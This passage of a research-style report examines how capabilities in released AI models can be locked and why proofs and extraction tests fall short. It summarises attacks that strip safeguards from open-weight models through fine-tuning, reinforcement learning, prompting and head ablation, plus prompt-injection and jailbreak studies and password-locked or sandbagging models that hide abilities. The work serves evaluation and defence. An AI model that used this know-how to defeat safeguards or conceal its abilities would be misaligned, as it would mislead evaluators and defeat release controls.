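HAWK, a signature scheme based on a different lattice problem, is a concrete example of a failure. In July 2026, Anthropic reported an attack that reduces the expected work of finding a key for the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, according to The Hacker News (2026). At a billion steps a second, that is a drop from about 585 years to under five minutes. The attack still takes exponential time, so it would not contradict a theorem stating only that no polynomial-time attack exists. The larger versions are still impractical to break,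 but the estimate for HAWK-512 fell from 2^150 to 2^108. CyberScoop reports that keys would have to double in size to restore the original security, and that Anthropic thinks this would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

Anthropic's November attack, by contrast, undermines an asymptotic claim about structured lattices but doesn't make the standards easier to break at their present sizes. A developer who publishes a locked model needs keys with a margin for attacks that nobody has found yet.

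The key also has to be as random as the proof assumes. In 2017 researchers found that a widely used chip library chose the prime numbers for its RSA keys badly. CircleID's *Two More Crypto Holes* (2017) reports that someone could break one of these 2048-bit keys in 17 days on a thousand rented processor cores for just over $40,000, while ordinary 2048-bit keys were unaffected.

### Mistakes in the proof

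A proof can also be wrong. In 2004 Phillip Rogaway published OCB2, a method for encrypting messages and detecting tampering, with a security proof. OCB2 became an international standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found that an attacker who could get one chosen message encrypted could forge another encrypted message. The cipher inside OCB2 was sound, but the proof used one component in a way that the component's own theorem didn't allow.

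Checking a proof in Lean should catch such mistakes, provided the formal statement is the right one. Knodel (2026) warns in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a formally verified proof may not have the security implications people attribute to it.

### Attacks that the definition leaves out

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef found a flaw in the protocol that protects Wi-Fi connections. It had gone unnoticed for 13 years, even though others had proved the protocol correct. A device and an access point exchange four messages to agree on a key. An attacker who replays the third message makes the device reinstall the same key and reset its counters, and can then decrypt some of the traffic. The proof correctly showed that the key stays secret, but it didn't cover when a device should install the key. A proof about a locked model could have the same gap if it showed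 that the key stays secret but not that the restricted capability stays hidden.

Proofs also commonly omit side channels, which are unintended signals such as how long a computation takes or how much power it uses. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) compares them to worn buttons on a keypad. If four buttons are worn and the code has four digits, only 24 possible codes remain instead of 10,000. The same article discusses an attack that used such signals against an implementation of Kyber without breaking the underlying mathematics.

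A careless key check on a server could leak the key through its response time. Suppose the check compares a submitted 16-byte key with the right one byte by byte and stops at the first mismatch. An attacker who can measure the delay precisely enough can find each byte separately, which takes at most 256 guesses per byte and 4,096 in total, instead of up to 2^128.

Most definitions also assume that keyholders keep the key secret. In 2007 hobbyists extracted a 16-byte key for HD DVD films from the memory of licensed player software and posted it online. The films were encrypted with AES, which nobody had broken. The licensing body could change the keys for new discs, but not for those already sold. Similarly, a leaked key would still unlock copies of a module that were already published.

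The restricted task may be defined too narrowly. The jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to the US government's order asked the model to fix flaws in a codebase, not to attack it. If a security game counted only working attacks, a locked model that listed every flaw for anyone who asked would pass, even though the list would give an attacker most of what they needed.

### The dispute over provable security

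Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, mathematicians who had helped develop elliptic-curve cryptography, argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004) that proofs of this kind are often misleading. They objected to the name "provable security" because the theorems are conditional and most users hear an unconditional promise. They preferred "reductionist arguments". They also pointed to published proofs with errors that had gone unnoticed for years, and to definitions that left out realistic attacks.

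Their most technical complaint was about the overhead of reductions. Suppose a problem takes 2^128 steps to solve and the reduction has to run the attacker 2^40 times. The theorem then rules out only attackers who need fewer than 2^88 steps, but designers often chose key sizes as if there were no loss. In a follow-up, Koblitz and Menezes showed that, at the recommended sizes, the theorem for a well-known random-number generator guaranteed security only against attackers with a negative running time, so it ruled out no real attacker.

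In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk published HMQV, a revised version of a key-agreement protocol that Menezes had helped design. Krawczyk argued that, because of HMQV's security proof, users could safely skip a check on the public keys they received. Menezes found attacks that recovered a victim's private key when users skipped the check, and he traced the problem to a mistake in the proof.

Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that the critics had confused misuse of the theory with faults in it. He argued that a flawed proof is a reason to write better proofs, and that giving up rigorous definitions would leave designers with only intuition. Ivan Damgård was more conciliatory in 2007. He agreed that people often misread what a theorem means in practice, and asked theorists and practitioners to be more explicit about it. Other cryptographers had been working on the overhead problem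 since the 1990s by stating theorems with exact running times and probabilities, so that designers can calculate the loss.

For locked models, the criticism applies much more to obfuscation proofs than to the proof for an encrypted module, whose reduction runs the attacker once and loses almost no security. Obfuscation proofs can lose enormous factors. The Machina iO team plans to ignore one of these factors in its prototypes, which is close to what Koblitz and Menezes complained about.

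### What remains after a failure

When someone breaks a scheme that has a correct proof, either the assumption is false at the chosen size or the attack lies outside the definition. Knowing which of these happened makes it easier to find what else is at risk. After the attack on SIDH, cryptographers could check which other schemes published the same kind of extra points. CIRG's assessment similarly uses the division between structured and unstructured lattices to separate the systems that need watching from those with stronger support. When Menezes broke HMQV, the faulty step in its proof showed that the check on public keys needed to be restored.

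Refuting an assumption also doesn't always break the scheme that relies on it. A reduction shows that anyone who can break the scheme can solve the underlying problem, but a solution to that problem may not provide an attack on the scheme. In that case, the scheme no longer has a proof, but its designers have time to replace it before anyone finds an attack.

That time is of little use for a model that anyone can download. CIRG recommends systems whose cryptography can be replaced quickly, which works for a web browser but not for an encrypted module that people have already saved. The developer has to prepare before publication, and CIRG's other suggestion, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, can help. For example, the developer can scramble the module with the output of two unrelated ciphers, each with its own random key. An attacker without the keys then learns nothing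 useful as long as at least one of the ciphers is secure.

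## What extraction tests can and cannot establish

Combining two ciphers makes an encrypted module safer, but there is no similar remedy for a lock that training has spread through a model's weights, because nobody has proved that such a lock is secure. The evidence for that kind of lock has to come from extraction tests, as does the evidence about what the public part of an encrypted module can do.

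A single successful extraction refutes the claim that a capability is hidden. Suppose testers spend $500 on fine-tuning a locked model, and it then does the restricted task as well as it does with the key, while a reference model stays poor at the task after the same treatment. The lock has failed at that budget, even if it withstood other attacks. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence, because other testers might succeed with different methods, more money or more skill. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a defender must show that no attack can succeed, although an attacker needs to demonstrate only one that does.

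Tests therefore give an upper bound on the cost of breaking a lock. After a successful $500 attack, the cost is at most $500, and later attacks can only lower that figure. A failed million-dollar attack doesn't show that the cost is above a million dollars, because someone else may know a $100 method. If no attack has succeeded, the only upper bound is the one that applies to every lock, the cost of training a comparable model from scratch. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that the worst behaviour testers find by varying the prompts is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

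### How much a run of failures is worth

Suppose that each attempt on a lock succeeds with the same unknown probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of *p* at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

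The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. For small *n*, the exact formula gives a somewhat lower figure.

| Attempts, all of which failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3.3 trillion | 2^−40, or about one in 1.1 trillion |

Three thousand failed extraction attempts don't rule out a true success rate of 0.1%, and at that rate an attacker who made another 3,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Cryptographers want the probability of success to be around 2^−40 or far smaller, which no experiment can establish directly. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2^−40 would take about 3.3 trillion attempts without a success. If each attempt were a one-minute fine-tuning run, a million processors would need more than six years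 to complete them.

Real tests rarely meet the assumption of independence either. When Claude Opus 5.5 tried hacking challenges without special access, Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 attempts, which would give a bound of about 6% on the success rate if the attempts were independent. But the model made five attempts at each of ten challenges, and attempts at the same challenge tend to fail for the same reason.

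A similar problem affected the tests of TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that real ones will fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) reported results against 28 "adversaries" and concluded that TAR was the first method to prove robust under the rigorous testing considered in the paper. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined the version meant to remove knowledge about biological weapons and found that 20 of the 28 adversaries were the same fine-tuning method on the same data with different settings. The TAR paper's main table also gave the average over all 28, whereas an attacker would use whichever worked best.

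Qi and colleagues then reran three of these attacks with the developers' own code, five times each, changing only the random seed, which sets, for example, the order of the training data. They measured accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. The developers had reported that two of the attacks had no effect and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the reruns, each attack's best run exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

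The tests of another defence, RepNoise, had used no randomness, because its developers had turned off shuffling of the training data. Repeating an attack with the same settings would always have given the same result, so each setting was in effect tested only once. When shuffling was turned on and the attack was run five times, the most successful run at two of the three learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

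### Attackers who choose

Even when calculated correctly, the 3/*n* bound applies only to attempts like those in the test. Suppose a flaw opens the lock for one prompt in 10^30. Testers who draw prompts at random will almost certainly miss it, and they will be right that random prompts have a negligible success rate. An attacker who can read the weights might work out that prompt and succeed on the first attempt. The definition of hiding covers every attacker within the budget, but one attacker's results don't limit how often another can succeed.

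Chip designers learned that a scheme that resists known attacks may still be insecure. A company that sends its circuit plans to an outside factory risks the factory making extra chips and selling them. In logic locking, the designer adds gates that depend on a secret key, and loads the key into each chip after manufacture. A chip with the wrong key gives wrong answers. The key may have a hundred bits or more, too many to guess, and designers supported their schemes by showing that they resisted the attacks known at the time.

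In 2015 Pramod Subramanyan, Sayak Ray and Sharad Malik published an attack that finds a working key for a locked chip by testing chosen inputs. The attacker has the locked chip's plans and one working chip, bought on the open market. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, finds an input on which two of the remaining candidate keys would produce different outputs. The attacker tries that input on the working chip and discards every key that would give a different output from the chip's, often a very large number at once. When no such input is left, any remaining key works. The researchers tested the attack on six published locking schemes and recovered a working key for 418 of 441 circuits.

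The next generation of schemes, such as SARLock and Anti-SAT, made each question eliminate only a few keys, so that the attack would take exponentially long. But this meant that with most wrong keys, a chip still gave the right answer to nearly every question, so it almost worked. Attackers also found ways to identify the added circuitry and cut it out. A 2017 scheme called SFLL came with a proof of security against the SAT attack. In 2019 Deepak Sirone and Subramanyan defeated 65 of 80 circuits locked with it, mostly by analysing the plans without using a working chip. The proof didn't rule this out because it covered only attackers who ask questions, not those who analyse the circuit's structure.

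White-box cryptography has a similar history, and its attackers have the same access as someone who downloads a locked model. It aims to let a customer's device decrypt something, such as a film, without revealing the key to the customer, who controls the device and can watch every step. In 2002 Stanley Chow and colleagues turned AES with a fixed key into a network of scrambled lookup tables. Two years later Olivier Billet, Henri Gilbert and Charaf Ech-Chatbi showed how to recover the key in about 2^30 steps, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. Others broke the revised designs that followed.

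A 2017 contest invited people to submit white-box AES programs and others to attack them. Attackers broke all 94 entries, and the longest-surviving entry lasted 28 days. Three entries in the 2019 contest were still unbroken when it closed, but Louis Goubin, Matthieu Rivain and Junwei Wang broke all three the following year. The attacks exposed the keys hidden in these programs, while AES itself remained secure. The only evidence that a program could hide its key from an attacker who could watch it run was that nobody had yet extracted the key.

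### How machine-learning defences fared

Defences for neural networks have followed much the same pattern for at least eight years. Athalye and colleagues studied defences against adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier gets them wrong. The usual attack makes many small changes to an image, using the network's gradient to find those that most increase its error. The team examined nine defences from one 2018 conference whose developers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access, leaving out two others that came with proofs. Seven of the nine made the gradient useless, so the usual attack failed even though the harmful images still existed. Using attacks that didn't depend on that gradient, the team defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Training on adversarial examples held up better, and the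 team's attacks on the best-known version didn't contradict its developers' claims.

After this, researchers began to test their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still defeated thirteen more defences whose developers had all attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen, and the paper concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

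The largest recent study of this kind for language models is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in a web page or document that an AI system reads). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. MELON, which relied partly on attackers not knowing a prompt it used internally, let through 76% of attacks that ignored how it worked and 95% of those that took its design into account. Kerckhoffs's principle guards against this reliance on secrecy by assuming that attackers know everything about a system except its key.

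More than 500 people took part in an online attack competition that Nasr and colleagues organised. On a selected set of scenarios, the researchers' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The researchers conclude that experiments "cannot prove that a defense is robust" and can at best fail to show that it is broken.

These twelve defences deal with prompts. Locks on released weights must also withstand attackers who can retrain the model, and they have done little better. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tried the simplest adaptation they could think of, to keep training. They surveyed fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning and tested six of them on four models at three learning rates, 72 runs in all. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest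 learning rate, all six defended versions ended up almost exactly as harmful as the undefended one.

However, some defences were weaker than others. One kept harmfulness low on one model throughout the attack, and in several other runs harmfulness rose only as the model's general ability fell. The second outcome might count as a success for the defence when the restricted capability is a dangerous skill.

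Another way to adapt is to use a kind of attack that the designers had not prepared for. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM, two defences meant to resist fine-tuning, against two well-known kinds of attack that involve no fine-tuning. Success rates rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, and TAR resisted the attacks better than SEAM.

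Not every adaptive attack works. Progent, a defence for AI agents, uses rules enforced outside the model to restrict what an agent may do. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a standard attack on Progent succeeded 4.2% of the time, and an attack written specifically for it succeeded 2.6% of the time. External rules may well be harder to get around with a prompt than trained behaviour is. But the paper covers only one handwritten adaptive attack, and it describes the contrast with trained defences as suggestive, not conclusive. Developers also continue to report defences that survive the developers' own adaptive tests, such as PATCHER in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Such reports need independent confirmation, because the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated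 had also survived their developers' adaptive tests.

### TamperBench

These results are hard to compare, partly because each team picks its own attacks, models and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a common test for safeguards on open-weight models that covers nine ways of tampering with a model. Most involve fine-tuning, some with harmful data and some with harmless data, and one alters the model's internal signals as it runs.

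For each combination of model and attack, the software tries 40 settings and keeps the most harmful result. Harmfulness is a score from 0 to 1 that reflects whether the model complies with dangerous requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. A result counts only if the model loses no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, an attack can appear to work while leaving the model of little use. One model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18% when the software selected settings for harmfulness alone.

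The main experiment used 21 models with up to eight billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Attacks could make all of them score above 0.74. The ordinary models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller experiments with fewer attacks, a model with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93, so being larger did not protect a model.

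Among the hardened models, TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the unprotected version. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

The team itself also applied seven defences to three models. Four left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the unprotected figure on both instruction-tuned models. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' general ability and still left most of the harmfulness in place. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

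A defence called Booster looked effective against a deliberately weakened attack, which was limited to 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful. After the researchers tuned Booster against this attack, it cut the harmfulness score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no setting of Booster or TAR kept the score below 0.82.

TamperBench measures whether a model can be made to comply with harmful requests, which is different from testing whether a capability stays hidden. A model that refuses to discuss viruses usually still has the knowledge, and the attacker only has to remove the refusal. If a lock kept the knowledge out of the public part of the model, the attacker would have to put it back, which is harder. TamperBench's results therefore don't predict how well an encrypted module or a secret rearrangement of the weights would resist attack. They are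 more relevant to password-locked models, which, like models that refuse, keep the capability in their weights.

### What developers report and what outsiders find

According to Casper and colleagues, papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. These figures are only roughly comparable, because one step usually processes a batch of examples, and several hundred steps with batches of 64 already amount to tens of thousands of examples. The results for TAR are easier to compare because both are in steps. Its developers claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, but Qi and colleagues recovered most of the hidden knowledge within 1,000.

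Even thousands of steps may not be much of an obstacle, since Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The cost of each step also depends on model size, batch size and hardware, so a budget in processor-hours or dollars would be more useful to someone deciding whether to release a model.

Most developers publish no such figure. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing the effects of tampering with the model. Others may have run tests without publishing them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) similarly found no evidence in public documents that leading developers were thoroughly testing their open models with the safeguards removed.

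There are some signs of change. The Chinese developer Z.AI was among the nine organisations whose reports didn't mention tampering tests. In November 2026 it and the safety organisation Concordia AI published guidelines, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which call worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open release. The guidelines also describe how vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 before Z.AI released its weights.

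### Making a failed attack count for more

Safes are rated for the attacks they withstand rather than certified as burglar-proof in general. Qi and colleagues give the example of the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe withstood an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for a locked model would name the hardware, hours, data and number of queries the testers used, the kinds of attack they tried, and how experienced they were. It would also show how the results changed as the effort increased. If the score on the restricted capability was still rising when testing ended, the testers stopped too early. Carlini and others have long recommended checking that doubling the length of an attack doesn't improve it, and Zloczower and colleagues applied the same idea by measuring harmfulness at 21 points during each attack.

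Testers need everything a real attacker would have, which for a released model means the full weights, the code and a description of the lock. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker, ranging from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with the resources of an AI developer. They explain that tests must also cover the more capable attackers, because a professional team that removes a safeguard can publish the altered model, and an ordinary user then only has to download it. A test by amateurs is therefore weak evidence about any open release, even if most of the model's users are amateurs.

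Testers should also be independent of the designers and motivated to break the lock. Designers know the lock best and should attack it themselves, as Nasr and colleagues recommend, but they tend to think of attacks they have already prepared for. Testers benefit from studying how the lock works before choosing a method. For example, Qi and colleagues noticed that some attacks on TAR failed because training became unstable in the first few steps, so they designed one that stayed stable. It recovered most of the model's knowledge much more reliably than the earlier attacks.

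The measure of success needs the same care. An earlier version of TAR scored 25% on the biology test, no better than guessing, when testers took the model's preferred answer letter as its answer. When they put the questions in the usual chat format and read the full answers, it scored over 45%, so the first scoring method had missed knowledge the model still had. Automatic graders are usually AI models too, so an attack may fool the grader instead of defeating the lock. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

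A reference model makes both outcomes easier to interpret. If an attack gives the locked and reference models the same restricted score, the attacker may have taught the capability from scratch. The two models must be alike in other respects, but this is hard to ensure. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) examines models that seem to resist harmful fine-tuning because their developers filtered the training data. The paper reproduces much the same resistance in an unfiltered model by changing its parameterisation, the way the weights represent what the network computes. Some of a lock's apparent strength may therefore come from settings that slow fine-tuning, and an attacker may be able to compensate for them.

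A failed attack is little evidence that a lock is strong if the attack wouldn't work on any lock. Testers can check by running it on one they know is weak. Roland and colleagues also ran their fine-tuning attack on the unlearning method MaxEnt. It reversed most of MaxEnt's removal, so an ineffective attack doesn't explain the much smaller gain on their own models. Athalye and colleagues suggest similar checks for image classifiers. For instance, an attacker who may change the image without limit should always succeed, and one with full access should do at least as well as one who can only send queries. If not, something is wrong with the attack. Passing these checks doesn't prove that a test is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that a defence can pass the whole list of checks and still owe its apparent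 strength to a misleading gradient.

Finally, a negative result becomes weaker evidence over time. The testers may have failed partly because they lacked engineering skill, and *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI agents are removing that obstacle by doing the engineering for their users. A developer can repeat the tests each year with better tools, but if the lock later fails, the developer can't recall weights that have been public for years.

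### What only a test can measure

Despite these limits, tests can measure things that proofs can't, such as how much virology knowledge the public part of an encrypted release already contains. When training has spread a lock across the model's weights, a successful extraction is also the quickest way to learn that the lock doesn't work.

A test can also use the model that the developer wants to release and a task close to the one that causes concern. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to solve hacking challenges in an environment where it could write and run code, and trained it for biology with access to a web browser. After this training, it still did worse than o3, which OpenAI already offered through its own servers. A theorem about ciphers could not have provided this comparison, which helped OpenAI decide whether to release the weights.

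Tests also measure how many hours and dollars an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating a defence as secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of processors can overcome it within a day. Still, needing a day on a cluster would deter some attackers, and a developer who knows the time and money required can compare them with what it would take to get the capability elsewhere.

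Testers work on the files that people will download. Suppose a developer encrypts a module correctly but forgets to delete an unencrypted copy from the release. The proof would still be valid for the encrypted file, but a tester who looked through the download would find the unencrypted copy within minutes.

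## Locks taught to a model by training

A password lock is the easiest lock to build, since the developer needs only ordinary fine-tuning and two sets of answers to the same questions. The only evidence about its strength comes from extraction tests.

### Two teachers and a password

The two sets of answers come from a strong model and a much weaker one. The developer trains the locked model on both, and the password determines which of them it should imitate:

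> password + question + password → the strong model's answer
>
> question alone, or with a wrong password → the weak model's answer

Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and David Krueger built the locks in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to study a different problem, whether safety evaluators could bring out an ability that a model was hiding. With a password lock, they could be certain that the model had the ability. They inserted a wrong password, such as "Swordfish is quite stabby," in four-fifths of the training prompts with poor answers, because the model might otherwise have learned to reveal the ability in response to any out-of-place sentence.

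The team then attacked its own locks without using the password. In the simplest attack, it fine-tuned the locked model on correct answers from another source, which was GPT-4 for code and maths.

| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Result of fine-tuning on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | One example often recovers most of the ability |
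| Maths problems | DeepSeek-Math 7B | Pythia-1B | One example often recovers most of the ability |
| Explaining errors in code | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | A few examples help a lot, but a large gap remains |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | A few hundred examples recover most of the ability |

The locked model could already program, so the example only had to push it towards one of the two behaviours it had learned. One example could not have taught a model to program. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk about the results, Krasheninnikov (2024) said that eight examples recovered most of the locked performance in maths.

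Multiple-choice questions took more examples, perhaps because each correct answer is a single letter, which gives the model much less information than a worked solution. The gap in explaining code errors seems to come from the examples the team used. When the team fine-tuned on the strong model's own answers instead, the model performed almost as well on all four tasks as it did with the password. Apart from the multiple-choice runs, each attack took about an hour on one H100 processor.

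The team also tried using a different password for each subject, as a developer might want to do to sell access by subject. Fine-tuning on 512 examples from one subject usually unlocked the others as well, although the results on MMLU varied by subject. Even fine-tuning the locked model on the weak model's poor answers slightly raised its score on two of the four tasks.

### When the attacker has no good examples

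These attacks need training examples from somebody who can already do the task. If the restricted capability is better than anything else available, an attacker may have only mediocre examples. The team simulated this by training the locked model on answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model. The locked model then did better than Llama-7B, but often much worse than it did with the password.

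An attacker who can recognise a correct answer but not write one can use reinforcement learning to try to unlock the model. In one version, called expert iteration, the locked model attempted 640 problems per round, and the team trained it on the best 64 answers. Fifty rounds required 32,000 graded answers. A typical reinforcement-learning run took about three hours on one processor. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the model's ability to write code and explain errors. It worked less well for maths, because a model that imitates Pythia-1B rarely solves a maths problem, which leaves few good answers to reward.

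A developer could exploit this weakness by making the locked behaviour useless. When the team trained locked models to produce random tokens without the password, reinforcement learning had no useful outputs to reinforce. But the random output made fine-tuning on correct examples only slightly less efficient. Attackers can also combine the two methods. In the team's tests, a little fine-tuning on mediocre answers often made subsequent reinforcement learning much faster.

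How hard it is to open a password lock depends mostly on what the attacker can get from sources other than the model. An attacker who wants the model to write hacking programs can check automatically whether a program breaks in. Checking a design for a biological virus may require a laboratory, so a lock on that capability might be harder to open.

### Harder locks

The locks above came from briefly fine-tuning a capable model, which may make them unusually shallow. To check this, the team trained tiny networks of 18 million weights to apply sequences of simple functions to digits. Some learned the lock from the start of training and others only afterwards. Those that learned it from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but all of them were eventually unlocked.

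Felix Hofstätter and colleagues built a tougher lock for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They combined a password with circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal signals on chosen topics instead of only changing its answers. They locked models on multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction and on programming problems, then compared ways of getting the abilities back:

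- Prompting, for example by showing the model solved questions or writing the first words of its answer, worked on the multiple-choice questions. It worked on both kinds of lock, although the circuit-broken models were harder to open and combining techniques helped.
- Activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's internal signals, failed on the multiple-choice questions.
- On programming, the circuit-broken models resisted everything except further training. Fine-tuning on correct solutions worked, and so did training the model to stop refusing requests.

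Circuit-breaking made prompting much less useful for open-ended tasks, which matters when the model runs on a server and attackers can only prompt it. It didn't stop an attacker who could train the model.

Larger models haven't been harder to unlock. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five versions of Llama-3.3-70B, some of them password-locked, and a second team try to identify which ones were hiding an ability. The second team classified only one of the five correctly when it could read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine internal signals, and two when it could also train the models. But training on a single correct answer to a question from the locked test fully restored the hidden ability in every locked model. Training on tasks that weren't locked or training against refusals didn't work.

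These locks were hard to detect but easy to open. In principle, anyone who can open a lock through training can also detect it, by checking whether the same training improves an unlocked model as much. But in this experiment, the training sometimes improved the unlocked models too, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model was locked. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models that hide abilities for reasons of their own may be harder to unlock than password-locked ones.

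An attacker who can edit the network may not need to train it. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared the activity of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, when it answered honestly and when it deliberately did badly. They then switched off a small share of the heads, those whose links to related heads had weakened most. On four models, this recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off random heads did on average, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. However, a prompt had told these models to do badly. To find the right heads in a password-locked model the same way, an attacker would need to record its activity while it answered well, which normally requires the password.

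None of these teams put much effort into making a lock survive fine-tuning. In a post about their paper, Roger and Greenblatt write that a company trying to hide its models' abilities could probably rig an evaluation based on fine-tuning. A developer who publishes the weights has less control, because the attacker chooses how to train them. Any resistance to fine-tuning then has to be built into the weights, and most such defences have failed when outsiders tested them.

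### Locks that only face prompts

Customers can't fine-tune a model that runs on the provider's server unless the provider lets them. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) proposes that providers sell individual abilities of these hosted models, such as maths or writing database queries. The system has no password, because the provider already knows who is logged in. For each ability a customer hasn't paid for, it attaches a small adapter that makes the model refuse requests for that ability.

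They attacked it with four jailbreaking methods, and at most 5% of the attempts succeeded, compared with between 12% and 97% against password locks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to earlier work, since He and colleagues trained their password locks to refuse instead of giving weak answers, and Greenblatt's team had made no special effort to resist jailbreaks. The measure is also crude, because an attack counted as successful if the answer contained no typical refusal words, such as "sorry", whether or not it was correct.

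All these tests used prompts. Even the most capable attacker, who had a copy of the locked model, used it only to find better prompts. He and colleagues leave out fine-tuning because their customers can't do it. If somebody published or stole the files, an attacker could do something even easier than fine-tuning and leave the adapters off, because the original model still has every ability and the adapters only suppress some of them.

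### Installing a rule means learning it

Fine-tuning bypasses the key check, so it doesn't show whether the check itself is secure. Outsiders can't work out a cryptographic check even from many examples of its use. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that training can't give a model a check this strong if the model learns the check's rule only from the labels on its training examples.

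The paper is about attackers who plant backdoors by adding doctored examples to the training data, and defenders who try to recover the rule that recognises triggers. With a lock, the developer takes the attacker's role by installing the rule, and an outsider takes the defender's role by trying to recover it. The trigger is an input with a valid key.

The verifier *V* is a function that returns 1 if an input carries a valid key and 0 if it doesn't. The developer draws *m* inputs from the input distribution *D*, labels each one with *V*, and gives this sample *S* to a training procedure, Train. *V* must affect training only through these labels, so the network's design, starting weights, training settings and all random choices must be independent of *V*. There must also be a quick test, *B*, that shows from the model's behaviour on an input *x* whether the lock has opened.

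Suppose the installation works, so that the model wrongly stays shut on at most a fraction ε₁ of valid inputs and wrongly opens on at most a fraction ε₀ of invalid ones. An outsider can then recover the rule as follows:

1. Collect *m* labelled inputs from *D*, as many as the developer used. Call this sample *S*′.
2. Run the developer's training procedure on *S*′. The outsider is assumed to know the procedure, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle.
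3. To judge a new input *x*, give it to the resulting model and check whether the lock opens. In symbols, the outsider's guess is *h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*′), *x*).

The developer's procedure learned everything it knew about *V* from *m* labelled examples, and the outsider has just run it on another *m* examples of the same kind. The outsider's copy is therefore as reliable as the developer's model:

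> Pr[*h*(*x*) ≠ *V*(*x*)] ≤ ε₁ Pr[*V*(*x*) = 1] + ε₀ Pr[*V*(*x*) = 0] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁).

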